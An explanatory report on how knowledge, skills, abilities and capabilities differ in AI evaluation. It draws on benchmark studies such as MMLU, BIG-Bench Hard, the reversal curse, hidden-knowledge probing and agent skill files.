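# How knowledge, skills, abilities and capabilities differ in the testing of AI systems

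## The four words and their competing definitions

AI evaluation measures what an AI system can do, usually by giving it problems and scoring its answers. Most of it now concerns large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to continue the text they are given. Researchers compare these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with fixed scoring, and four words recur when people report the results. They say that a model "knows" chemistry, "has the skill" of programming, "has the ability" to reason, or "is capable of" breaking into a computer network. In testing, these are different claims, and evidence for one does not necessarily settle the other three, even though the words are nearly interchangeable in everyday speech.

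Column addition illustrates the differences between the four words. To add 47 and 38, one adds 7 and 8 to get 15, writes the 5, carries the 1, and then adds 4, 3 and 1 to get 8, giving 85. A system that can state the rule for carrying has knowledge, and one that can apply the rule to this sum and others like it has a skill. If it is also good with quantities in general, so that it copes with fractions, rates and puzzles it wasn't taught, it has an ability, which psychologists would call quantitative reasoning. If it would get such sums right whenever asked, under stated conditions (two-digit numbers, one attempt, no calculator), it has a capability.

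It is possible to have one of these without another. A child who can recite the rule for column addition but forgets to carry the 1 has the knowledge without the skill. A program that passes every sum to a calculator has the capability to add, if the conditions allow a calculator, but no skill at column addition. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) reports a gap like the child's in GPT-3, an early language model. GPT-3 correctly completed a sentence about the order of operations in arithmetic, listing parentheses, exponents, multiplication and so on, but it completed "(1 + 1) × 2 =" with 3. One pair of prompts is weak evidence, but the wider results fit the same pattern. Nine of the ten subjects on which GPT-3 scored lowest were scientific or mathematical ones that rely on calculation. Hendrycks and colleagues guessed that the model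 picked up facts from text more readily than procedures.

### From a score to a claim

A task is a kind of problem together with a way of scoring it, and an item is one instance of the task. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) use addition as their example of a task and 3 + 5 as an instance. Performance is the score on given items under given conditions, and it is the only thing in this vocabulary that anyone observes directly.

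Everything else is a construct, a property that testers infer from performance. The entry on AI model evaluation in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS) gives the example of a researcher who wants to know whether a model can do mathematics. She chooses multiplying three-digit numbers as the task, writes 1,000 items, and scores the answers by accuracy (the share that are exactly right) or by mean error (how far off they are on average). The choice of metric matters because a model that misses every product by one scores zero on accuracy but very well on mean error. With either metric, she still has to infer from the score whether the model can do mathematics.

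That step can fail in both directions. A system may succeed without the construct because the items contain a shortcut. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) reports one in a popular reasoning benchmark that asked models to name a shape from its drawing commands. Whenever the commands contained three line segments, the answer was "triangle", so a model could answer correctly without working out any geometry. Contamination, the presence of test items or close copies in a system's training data, has a similar effect.

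A system may also fail an item even though it has the construct being tested, because the item adds another source of difficulty. Zhou and colleagues give the example of ten simple additions scored as one item, which is correct only if all ten answers are. If a model gets each sum right 95 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, it will pass the item about 60 percent of the time (0.95 to the tenth power). The item is much harder than a single addition, though it requires no more quantitative reasoning.

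Reliability and construct validity are two qualities of a test that people often confuse. Reliability is how consistent a test's results are when the test is repeated. *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) checked one aspect of it by giving models multiple-choice questions under 24 styles of prompt. Scores varied by 4 to 5 percent across prompts on the older MMLU benchmark, and by about 2 percent on MMLU-Pro, the paper's harder version. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct it is said to measure. The triangle items could have been perfectly reliable and still had very little construct validity.

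The usual way to make the link precise is an equation, which Sühr, Salaudeen and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, set out for personality tests. In words:

score on an item = baseline + loading × trait + noise

The loading is how much the score changes when the trait changes by one unit (formally, the covariance of score and trait divided by the variance of the trait). Psychologists estimate loadings from the answers of a sample of people, and the estimates hold for people like those in the sample. Sühr and colleagues imagine sixth-graders sitting an undergraduate mathematics exam, whose scores might differ mostly because some can look up answers on a hidden phone. Similarly, failing to carry in 47 + 38 may well go with weaker quantitative reasoning among children who have had the same lessons, but a difference between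 two language models on this sum may reflect only how many sums were in each model's training data.

### Four definitions of "ability"

The standard sources disagree most about the word "ability", and two of them come from the same government department. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), which cover the testing of job applicants, define an ability as a present competence to do something that is observable or has an observable product. Federal job announcements treated an ability as the capacity to apply several pieces of knowledge and several skills at once.

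The department also sponsors O*NET, a database of occupations. Its *Abilities* file, which rates 910 occupations on 52 abilities, defines abilities as "enduring attributes of the individual that influence performance". *Data Sources and Limitations for Occupational Skills* gives the companion definitions of knowledge, as organized sets of principles and facts, and of skills, as developed capacities that help a person learn or gain knowledge faster.

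In *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, a chapter for the OECD, Hernández-Orallo distinguishes abilities from skills by how they develop. He defines abilities as potentials that allow a person to acquire skills and knowledge. Abilities stay fairly stable through much of adult life, while people learn, improve and forget skills all the time. His examples of skills are solving differential equations, programming in Python, playing the guitar and working in teams.

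Zhou, Hernández-Orallo (the senior author) and colleagues define the terms in yet another way. In their glossary, a "capability" is a positive property that is usually innate, and an "attainment" is one that is usually acquired, such as knowledge or a specialised skill. "Ability" is measured as the level of demand at which a system has a 0.5 chance of answering correctly, where demand is how much of something an item requires.

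The table applies each definition to a model that adds two-digit numbers reliably and about which nothing else is known.

| Source | What an ability is | Where knowledge and skill come in | Does the model have an ability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Department of Labor | A present competence to do or produce something observable | In hiring practice, the ability consists in using them together | Yes; the sums are the proof |
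| O*NET | A lasting attribute that influences performance | Separate categories; skills help a person learn | The sums alone cannot settle it |
| Hernández-Orallo | A potential from which skills and knowledge develop | They are what abilities produce | The sums show a skill; the ability is whatever let it learn |
| Zhou and colleagues | The demand level at which success is a coin toss | Both count as "attainment" | It has a level on some scale, and easy sums give only a lower bound |
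| Usage adopted here | A general trait, inferred from many kinds of task, that helps predict performance on new ones | Knowledge is information held and usable; a skill is a learned procedure for one kind of task | Not shown; it has a skill or some substitute for one, and a capability under the tested conditions |

The definitions conflict most over whether ability comes before or after skill. In federal hiring, ability results from knowledge and skill. For Hernández-Orallo, ability comes first and skill develops from it. A quick learner with no training for a job therefore has plenty of ability by his definition, but none for that job by the Department of Labor's. An older description of O*NET's categories matches his view, placing abilities among the enduring characteristics that may influence a worker's capacity to acquire knowledge and skills.

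The definitions also conflict in two less obvious ways. One conflict is over time, since "present" and "enduring" are different requirements. The other is over "skill", which is a means of learning in one set of definitions and can be playing the guitar in another. Even with a careful glossary, Zhou and colleagues write "ability profile" in some places in their main text and "capability profile" in others for what looks like the same object.

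From here on, knowledge is information that a system holds and can retrieve or use. A skill is a learned procedure for doing one kind of task well. An ability is a general trait, inferred from performance on many kinds of task, that helps predict performance on new ones. A capability is what a system would reliably succeed at, under stated conditions, if given the task. A fifth word, propensity, means what a system tends to do, which may be much less than what it can do.

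The reasons for reserving "ability" for a general trait are mostly practical. If the word meant any observable competence, there would be no word left for the general trait that people usually have in mind when they say a model can reason. "Innate" and "enduring" suit people better than machines. Nearly everything a language model can do comes from training, and its developers can train it again, so a definition based on innate traits would apply to very little. The predictive part of the definition still applies to machines. An ability in this sense is a trait that shows up across many tasks and helps predict performance on the next one. Zhou and colleagues' coin-toss level is one way to quantify such a trait.

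This report uses "capability" in the conditional sense because people who test for dangerous uses need a word for what a system could do if somebody asked, whatever inner trait or outside tool makes it possible. The drawback is that many authors, including Zhou and colleagues, use "capability" for a general trait, so their sentences must be reworded to fit this report's terms.

### How benchmark papers ran the words together

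Sühr and colleagues argue that researchers have come to describe benchmarks in broader terms, while the kind of score benchmarks produce has stayed the same. The makers of early image collections such as MNIST and ImageNet called them datasets or databases for checking a model's accuracy. By the mid-2020s, papers were describing benchmarks as measures of "general reasoning" and even "intelligence".

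The drift is real, but the starting point was less tidy than Sühr and colleagues suggest. MMLU, a benchmark published by Hendrycks and colleagues in 2020, has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. Sühr and colleagues quote its aim of measuring knowledge acquired during pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training. But according to the abstract, the test also requires "problem solving ability", and one sentence in the section on science subjects lists knowledge of empirical methods, fluid intelligence and procedural knowledge as requirements. A single score was therefore meant to measure knowledge, something like skill and something like ability. In *UL2* (2022), a paper about a language model of that name, "problem solving ability" had become "problem solving skills".

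Wang and colleagues describe MMLU in their abstract as mostly knowledge-driven. As evidence, they found that letting models reason step by step before answering raised GPT-4o's score by 19 percent on their harder version of the test but tended to lower scores on the original. Yet their introduction lists MMLU among popular benchmarks that measure "such general intelligence". Sühr and colleagues object that the creators of those benchmarks had not claimed this.

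In *MMLU-Pro*, Wang and colleagues examined 120 of GPT-4o's wrong answers and attributed 39 percent to flawed reasoning, 35 percent to missing subject expertise, and 12 percent to calculation errors. These are roughly failures of ability, knowledge and skill, respectively, but the headline accuracy of 72.6 percent does not distinguish between them.

BIG-Bench is a collection of more than 200 language tasks, and BIG-Bench Hard is a subset of 23 of them. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) lists the criteria used to choose the subset. The selectors dropped tasks with more than three subtasks, fewer than 103 examples, or no human scores for comparison. They also dropped tasks that a program could not mark by multiple choice or exact match, and tasks on which the best model already beat the average human rater. These criteria selected tasks that were convenient to mark and hard for the models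 of the time, whether or not the tasks required reasoning.

Within two years, papers were describing the leftover tasks as tests of reasoning. *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) describes them as designed to assess advanced "reasoning, understanding and problem-solving capabilities". *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a survey, describes them as assessing "general reasoning abilities", and *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) labels them "Complex Reasoning".

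Kazemi and colleagues kept this interpretation when they built a harder successor, BIG-Bench Extra Hard. They studied the original benchmark's 23 tasks and identified eleven "broad reasoning skills" behind them, including humour understanding and performing arithmetic operations. They then listed twelve further skills that the new benchmark should cover, and defined nearly all of them as "the ability to" do something. They define one of these skills, knowledge-intense reasoning, as an ability that depends on knowledge. Later papers vary the terms again. Kazemi and colleagues wrote that each new task probes a similar reasoning "capability", but *ReSyn* (2026) uses "skill" instead, and a single paragraph of *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026) uses "skill", "competencies" and "capabilities".

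Kazemi and colleagues can fairly argue that the breadth of BIG-Bench Extra Hard makes it a good proxy for general reasoning, but breadth is only part of what an ability claim needs. An average over many tasks can rise for narrow reasons. *ReSyn* reports that a model trained on synthetic reasoning problems reached 14.29 percent overall accuracy on the benchmark, a relative gain of about 27 percent over the comparison model. The trained model did better on 6 of the 23 tasks and worse on 1, and the researchers acknowledge that large gains on a subset of tasks may lie behind the total. Calling that total "general reasoning" leads readers to think a trait improved, when the figures fit equally well with the model having picked up a few skills.

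### What each claim lets one predict

A claim is worth making if it tells you something you haven't already observed, and here the four words part company most clearly.

A system that knows the carrying rule in addition should be able to state it when the question is reworded, recognise a correct version among wrong ones, and perhaps spot the mistake in someone else's sum. Knowing the rule isn't enough reason to expect the system to get 47 + 38 right. GPT-3, for example, could describe the order of operations but sometimes failed to apply it.

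Skill at a task lets a tester predict performance on similar items. A system skilled at adding two-digit numbers that solves 56 + 27 can be expected to solve 64 + 19. The tester has to find out whether the prediction also holds for variations such as five-digit numbers, and it does not extend to other tasks. Hernández-Orallo gives the example of chess. Computers reached superhuman play in the late 1990s, but machines took roughly another 20 years to reach human level at Go, using a completely different approach. Their skill at chess had given observers almost no basis for predicting their performance at Go.

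Predicting how a system will perform on unfamiliar kinds of task requires a claim about its abilities, which makes ability claims the most valuable kind and the hardest to justify. Zhou and colleagues give an example in which a system's levels on four abilities are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a new item demands levels of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system should fail because the item demands level 4 on the second ability and the system is only at level 2. A model that averages 79.8 percent on a mathematics competition will fail about a fifth of the problems, but the average doesn't show which ones. Predictions from abilities are probabilistic and can be wrong. If a model's supposed level of quantitative reasoning predicted its results on new quantitative tasks no better than guesswork, there would be no reason to keep calling it an ability.

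A claim about capability is a narrower and more practical prediction, for example that a system will nearly always succeed when set to add two-digit numbers under stated conditions. One can make this prediction without knowing how the system adds. The prediction no longer applies if the conditions change, for instance if the numbers are given as a photograph of someone's handwriting. Nor does it cover whether the system will add numbers when nobody asks, which is a question of propensity. A wrong answer, such as 75, counts against the capability only if the tester had actually set the system to add and had given it whatever the stated conditions allow.

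## What it means for a model to know something

Under the definition above, a system knows something only if it can retrieve or use it. Language models often store facts that they cannot produce when asked.

### Knowing that, knowing how and knowing with

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished "knowing that" something is the case from "knowing how" to do something, and argued that knowing how is more than knowing facts about the activity. Ackerman's *Abilities and skills*, a chapter for the OECD on comparing people with machines, builds on the same distinction. Declarative knowledge (knowing that) is factual, and includes both isolated facts and organised bodies of fact such as the periodic table. Procedural knowledge (knowing how) consists of sequences of actions. Writing out the score of a Beethoven sonata from memory takes declarative knowledge, while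 playing it competently on a piano takes procedural knowledge, which a person can have without being able to write down any of the score.

Knowing the steps of a task and being able to do it need different tests. A written exam can show that a trainee barber knows the steps of a haircut, but an examiner has to watch the trainee cut hair to find out whether they can do it. Ackerman adds tacit knowledge, or "knowing with", which is background knowledge that people can't put into words but that shapes how they perceive and judge things. He thinks it may matter for success in some jobs, but nobody can yet test for differences in it, mainly because it is hard to articulate.

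In this report, "skill" includes procedural knowledge. The rest of this section is about declarative knowledge, which is what people usually mean when they say a model knows chemistry.

### Recognising an answer and recalling it

Many knowledge benchmarks, including MMLU, are multiple choice. Ackerman notes that such tests depend mainly on recognising the correct answer, whereas recalling it requires deeper knowledge in people and may do so in machines too.

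A multiple-choice score can overstate how much a model knows, partly because the model can guess. Suppose a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses blindly among four options on the rest. Its expected score is k + (1 − k)/4, so an expected score of 70 percent means it knows only 60 percent of the answers. Even this corrected figure is too high if the model can rule out some options without knowing the answer. For example, given 47 + 38 and the options 85, 82, 91 and 79, a model can pick 85 just by knowing that 7 + 8 ends in a 5.

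In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) show how much partial information can help a model answer multiple-choice questions. They tested OLMo 2, a family of language models with public training data, on events after the models' cutoff date. To screen out anything the models might already know, they first posed each question without options, 11 times to each of three models, and discarded it if any answer was correct. When the options were restored, the largest model chose correctly about 44 percent of the time and the smallest about 33 percent. Presumably the larger model was better at ruling out implausible options. It is hard to see these scores as knowledge of the events, since no model had answered any of these questions correctly without the options.

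### Where a fact can be lost

The same wrong answer on a test can have several causes, which call for different remedies. The model may never have encountered the relevant fact in training. It may have stored the fact in a form it can't retrieve, or be able to retrieve it only when the question resembles the training text. It may also retrieve the fact but fail to combine it with others.

Outsiders usually can't check what a model has read, but OLMo 2's training data is open, so Ye and colleagues could generate multiple-choice questions from documents in it. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), answered 83 percent correctly on academic material and 80 percent on web material, against 44 percent on events that came after the training data. This gap exaggerates the effect of exposure, because the screening kept only later-event questions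 that the models had failed. Still, exposure isn't sufficient for a model to know something, since the model missed about a fifth of the questions on material it had been trained on.

A model can store a fact without being able to retrieve it to answer a question. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) showed this in *Physics of Language Models* by training small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave six facts, such as birth date, university and employer. They then trained the models further on questions and answers about half of the people, and tested them with questions about the other half. With one biography per person, always in the same sentence order, a model could reproduce the biographies almost perfectly but answered only 9.7 percent of the test questions correctly. With five biographies per person, differing in wording and sentence order, a model answered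 96.6 percent correctly.

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers, known as probes, to predict each fact from the numbers the network computes as it reads a biography. In the model trained on single biographies, a probe could identify the employer only about 2 percent of the time until the model reached the word just before the employer's name. The model seemed to have tied the employer to the preceding string of facts rather than to the person, so a question containing only the person's name did little to help it retrieve the employer. In the model trained on varied biographies, probes could identify all six facts almost as soon as the name appeared.

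These were small models trained on artificial text, whereas current models are trained on text that words popular facts in many ways. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, looked for the same problem in 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as "encoded" if the model, given the passage leading up to it, could complete the sentence or answer a question placed at the end. They counted it as "known" only if the model could answer four questions about it without the passage. The strongest models encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts but failed to recall 26 to 34 percent directly.

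Part of that gap comes from the definitions. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tasks, but as known only if it passes all four questions. A model with an independent 90 percent chance of passing each task would encode 99 percent of facts but know only 66 percent, even if every fact were equally easy to retrieve. But real failures are concentrated among rarer facts. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5 percent of facts from the most visited pages and 94.5 percent from the least visited. Among the encoded facts, it directly recalled 84.6 percent of the popular ones and 63.3 percent of the rare ones. This is good evidence of a retrieval problem, at least for facts of the kind found in Wikipedia.

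A model may be able to retrieve a fact from one direction or wording but not from another. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 extra training on invented facts such as "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne". When given a description and asked for the name, the model was right 96.7 percent of the time for facts it had learned with the description first, but almost never for facts it had learned with the name first, even though the training data included 30 paraphrases of each fact. In the latter case, it assigned the correct name no higher a probability than a random one. Models could easily reverse a statement if it was in the prompt, so the difficulty lay in retrieving the fact from memory rather than in understanding that the relation ran both ways.

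Berglund and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in questions about real people. GPT-4 could name a parent of a celebrity 79 percent of the time, which produced 1,573 pairs of parent and child. Given the parents from those pairs, it could name the child only 33 percent of the time, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but couldn't name her son when given her name. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proposed also training models on text with the word order reversed and names kept intact. This greatly improved performance on reversed questions for the same amount of computing.

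The reversal curse is much weaker in current models. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 could directly recall 82.9 percent of encoded facts when the question followed the order of the source text, and 74 percent when it reversed that order. In multiple-choice questions, which test recognition, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models, and were easier for nine. This suggests that the models had stored a link between the two names but couldn't always use it to recall one name from the other.

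Wording seems to matter less than direction, at least for ordinary questions. Calderon and colleagues compared questions close to the source text with more natural rephrasings and found no significant difference in any of 104 statistical tests. But *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), which used more than 2,000 probes on four families of models, reports that the internal signals separating true from false statements weaken as the statements become less like training text. A natural rephrasing may be too small a change to expose this weakness.

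A model might recall two facts separately but fail to combine them. For example, it might know who wrote a novel and whom that author married, but fail when asked for the spouse of the novel's author. The experiments above don't isolate this failure. Allen-Zhu and Li left reasoning over stored facts to a separate paper, and Calderon and colleagues' questions each concern a single fact. A test for this failure needs to ask for each fact separately as well as for the combination. If a model recalls each of two facts 80 percent of the time, and the misses are independent, it should get the combined question right 64 percent of the time even if it has no trouble combining them. Only a score below that would point to a problem with combining the facts.

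### Recall after thinking

Many current models can generate intermediate text before they answer, which developers call thinking or reasoning. This helps with long calculations and, less obviously, with remembering simple facts, such as where a band played its first concert. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning let models answer simple factual questions that they could practically never answer without it. Calderon and colleagues found that in models built for thinking, it recovered 40 to 65 percent of the encoded facts that the models had failed to recall directly, but at most 20 percent of the facts they hadn't encoded. This suggests that thinking mostly helps models retrieve what they have already stored, although a model that had stored more related facts could also deduce an answer from them more easily.

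Thinking narrowed the gap between popular and rare facts, and cut GPT-5's disadvantage on reversed questions from 9 points to 2. But *Thinking to Recall* reports that when a model invents facts while thinking, its final answer is more likely to be wrong.

Models also don't necessarily use thinking well when recalling facts. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four reasoning models on trivia and search-style questions, with and without an instruction to think step by step. It concluded that the models' default reasoning was not their best for recall, and that further training could improve it. Anyone reporting the results of a knowledge test therefore has to state whether the model was allowed to think and how it was prompted to do so.

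### Hidden knowledge

If recall is so dependent on conditions, it is tempting to skip the answers and look for knowledge inside the model. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, set out to measure whether models hold more factual knowledge than they express. They defined knowing a fact as ranking correct answers to a question above plausible incorrect ones. For a given question:

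K = number of correct–incorrect pairs ranked the right way round ÷ total number of such pairs

The full definition averages K over all rewordings of the question, and a model has perfect knowledge of the fact if K equals 1. A model's K can vary with the method used to score answers for the ranking. External methods use only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of generating an answer, or of responding "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. Internal methods can also use the network's intermediate computations. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal method gives a higher average K than every external method, by more than chance would explain.

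One of their examples is the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?". The B58 is a bus made by Volvo, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma 2 9B, a small model from Google, produced these scores:

| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probability of calling it true | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
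| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

Two correct and four incorrect candidates make eight pairs. By probability of generation, "Volvo" ranks above three wrong answers but below "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" ranks above none, so K is 3/8. The probe ranks both correct answers above all four wrong ones, so K is 1. By this definition, the model perfectly knew who made the bus, even though the answer it was most likely to generate was "BMW".

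The study tested Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B using about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question the researchers sampled 1,000 answers, had another language model mark them, and added the correct answer if it hadn't come up. They trained the probe on separate questions, mostly ones the model could answer. In all 12 combinations of model and question type, the probe gave a higher K than any external method. The relative gap averaged 40 percent and ranged from 14 percent for Llama to 57 percent for Gemma.

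In 7.2 percent of questions, the probe ranked the answers perfectly even though the model hadn't produced a correct one in 1,000 attempts. This limits how useful the hidden knowledge is in practice. The models' default answers were right 21.2 percent of the time on average, and using the probe to choose among the sampled answers raised this to 23.7 percent. Accuracy would have reached 32.0 percent if the correct answer had always been among the candidates.

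The definition is clear and measurable, but it is more lenient than it sounds because K depends only on how the answers are ranked. In the Volvo example, the probe gave "Volvo" a score of 0.080, which means the answer is very probably wrong, but K was still 1 because the wrong answers scored slightly lower. The study also used only one wording per question, so a K of 1 doesn't show that the model would still know the answer if the question were rephrased. The definition doesn't require related knowledge either, so a model could count as knowing that Paris is the capital of France without knowing that Paris is in France.

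A probe shows what researchers can extract from a network, which may differ from what the model itself can use. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, argue that most of what people call hidden knowledge is already visible in the output probabilities. They asked a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed logically from its premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time. A probe ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones in 96 percent of pairs, and the model's output probabilities for "yes" and "no" did so in 89 percent. The model was so biased towards "yes" that the differences in probability never changed its answer. Adjusting a single number, the cutoff between the two answers, raised accuracy from 50 to 81 percent. In a version of the model with 8 billion parameters, the probe had almost no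 advantage over the output probabilities.

This explains less of *Inside-Out* than it might seem to. A uniform lean towards "yes" would not change the order of the answers, so it would not lower K. The external methods that the probe beat also already included the probability of answering "True". A different result from Villuri and colleagues casts more doubt on probes. When models wrote out their own conclusions, ten features of the visible text, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness at least as well as the probes did. A probe may therefore be detecting what an answer looks like. Short names of people and companies offer fewer such clues than whole sentences, but they probably still offer some. The largest model in either study had 9 billion parameters, so the question remains open for frontier systems.

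Calderon and colleagues suggest another interpretation, that a model may produce apparently hidden facts in the right context. For most purposes, a fact that a model can't produce in 1,000 attempts is better described as stored than as known under those conditions. The claim must specify the conditions, because a different prompt or more training might make the fact retrievable. This matters especially in tests of hazardous knowledge.

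### How factual tests score guesses and refusals

Most factual tests are "closed-book", meaning that the model has to answer from memory. They measure how often its short answer matches the recorded one, so it matters how missing answers are treated. Calderon and colleagues collected eight responses to each question and had a language model label each one correct, incorrect, partly correct, or unattempted or unverifiable. A question's grade was the number of correct responses divided by the number of correct and incorrect ones, ignoring the rest. A grade above 0.5 was a pass.

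Suppose a model gives three correct answers and one wrong one, and declines to answer four times. Because refusals are excluded, it scores 3/4 and passes, but counting them as failures would lower its score to 3/8, a fail. The choice made little difference in the study's data, where fewer than 5 percent of responses fell into the excluded categories, but it would matter for a model that refused more often.

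The way a test scores refusals affects when a model should answer. If a refusal scores the same as a wrong answer, the model should always guess. If the score excludes refusals, the model can raise it by answering only the easiest questions, so the score means little without the share of questions attempted. Penalizing wrong answers is a compromise. If a correct answer scores 1 point, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer minus p, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above p/(1 + p). That threshold is 50 percent for a penalty of 1 and 75 percent for a penalty of 3.

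Such a rule rewards a model for knowing what it doesn't know. Ye and colleagues tested this by asking OLMo models to judge their own answers. The largest model judged correctly 84 percent of the time on academic facts from its training data, but only 55 percent of the time on one set of questions about later events. The 84 percent doesn't show self-knowledge by itself, because 83 percent of the model's answers on those facts were right, and it could have scored nearly as well by approving everything. The smallest model's scores are close to what it would have got by rejecting almost all its answers. To detect self-knowledge, a test has to measure whether the model approves its right answers more often than its wrong ones.

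### When the system can search the web

Ackerman observes that much declarative knowledge can now be found by web search, and asks whether a fair test of a machine should allow it outside sources such as databases. The answer depends on what the test is meant to show. A correct answer given without search is evidence of what the model has stored and can retrieve, while one given with search is evidence of a capability to find and report facts under those conditions, much as passing 47 + 38 to a calculator shows a capability to add.

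Search also changes the causes of failure. A system with search could answer correctly even when a fact was missing from its training, such as something that happened last week. But it can fail by not searching when it should, writing a poor query, trusting a bad page or misreading a good one. It can also find the test's answers online, which would inflate its score even if the training data weren't contaminated. Running the same questions with and without search, and recording which pages the system opens, helps to separate these cases.

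Calderon and colleagues argue that even when models can search, they still need stored knowledge for speed, fluency and making connections across contexts. A model also has to use what it already knows to choose its search terms and to notice when a page is wrong.

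## What a skill is and how it is measured

Because a skill is a learned procedure, a tester can't establish that a system has it by asking the system to state the rule. Research on how people learn procedures helps explain why knowing a rule and being able to apply it don't always occur together.

### How people acquire a skill

In *Human Performance* (1967), the psychologists Paul Fitts and Michael Posner described three stages of skill learning. In the cognitive stage, learners follow instructions and attend to every step. In the associative stage, they link the steps and make fewer mistakes. In the autonomous stage, they perform quickly and with so little attention that they can often do something else at the same time. When adding 47 and 38, a child in the cognitive stage mutters "seven plus eight is fifteen, write the five, carry the one", while a practised adult writes 85 and may not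 remember carrying the one.

John Anderson proposed a mechanism for this change in *Acquisition of Cognitive Skill* (1982). Beginners store the instructions as declarative knowledge and have to retrieve and interpret them at each step, which is slow and strains short-term memory. With practice, they build rules that link a condition directly to an action, such as "if a column adds up to more than 9, write the last digit and add 1 to the next column". Anderson called this process knowledge compilation. It merges several steps into one and builds the needed facts into the rule, so people don't have to retrieve them. Once people can carry out the procedure automatically, they no longer need the original instructions and may become unable to state them, which is one reason experts can be poor at explaining what they do.

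Training is a network's counterpart to practice, since it adjusts the network's parameters over many examples, but it doesn't have to begin with a stated rule. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict text that contains both finished sums and explanations of carrying. It can get better at the sums without using the explanations, and the two need not agree. A model following instructions in its prompt is the closest counterpart to the cognitive stage.

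Speed is a classic sign of an autonomous skill in people, but it reveals little about an AI model. Jo and Wilson (2026) point out in *Position*, a paper on the theory behind AI evaluation, that a model's response time depends mostly on hardware, network delays and how the operator batches requests. The amount of reasoning a model writes before answering may be more informative, though it also depends on how developers and users configure the model.

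### What "skill" means in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers use the word "skill" for several things, some of which aren't learned procedures. In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023), Sanjeev Arora and Anirudh Goyal treated skills as hidden components that many tasks share. They assumed that each piece of text draws on a few skills from a large set. They argued, from the known rate at which prediction errors shrink as models grow, that larger models become competent at larger combinations of skills, including some that would be new to the model. With 1,000 skills, there are about 8 trillion possible sets of five, so no training text could cover them all. The theory helped to explain how models might do things nobody had trained them to do, but its skills are mathematical assumptions, and testers can't use it to find out whether a particular model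 has a given skill.

In benchmark design, a skill is usually a label attached to an item or to a step in solving it, as when Kazemi and colleagues listed the reasoning skills behind BIG-Bench Hard. The labels can be much finer. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) divided tasks into "atomic operations", which are basic actions on concrete objects with identifiable results. One task, on cleaning laboratory data, required removing incomplete records, standardising number formats and using normal physiological ranges to spot values in the wrong unit. Such labels describe what a task requires, but a model may not go through the labelled steps when it solves the task.

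Since late 2025, "skill" has also meant a folder of instructions, scripts and other resources that an agent (a model that acts through software tools) can find and load as it works. Anthropic introduced these folders in *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) and made the format an open standard in December 2025. By 20 December, the standard's homepage listed GitHub, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex among the adopters, according to the programmer Willison (2025). Agents see only the folders' names and descriptions at first, and load the full instructions when a task calls for them. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted about 2 million of these skills in a snapshot from spring 2026, probably with some duplicates.

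A skill file for column addition would contain the rule for carrying. In this report's terms, the file is written knowledge about a procedure, like a barber's manual.

### What skill files add

*SkillsBench* has 87 tasks in fields such as finance, cybersecurity and natural science, most of which would take a specialist over an hour. Li and colleagues ran each task with and without expert-written skill files, using 18 combinations of a model and a harness, the software that feeds a model its inputs and runs its tools. Each combination had three attempts per condition, and a program checked the results. With the files, the average pass rate rose from 33.9 to 50.5 percent. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. An earlier edition, summarised in *SoK* (2026), tested seven combinations and found almost the same average gain from a lower starting pass rate.

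The benefit to users is probably smaller than this. While building the benchmark, Li and colleagues rejected tasks on which the files made no measurable difference, which tends to exaggerate the average effect. They also screened out files that gave away answers, but some of the most useful content concerned details that the checking programs tested, such as file formats.

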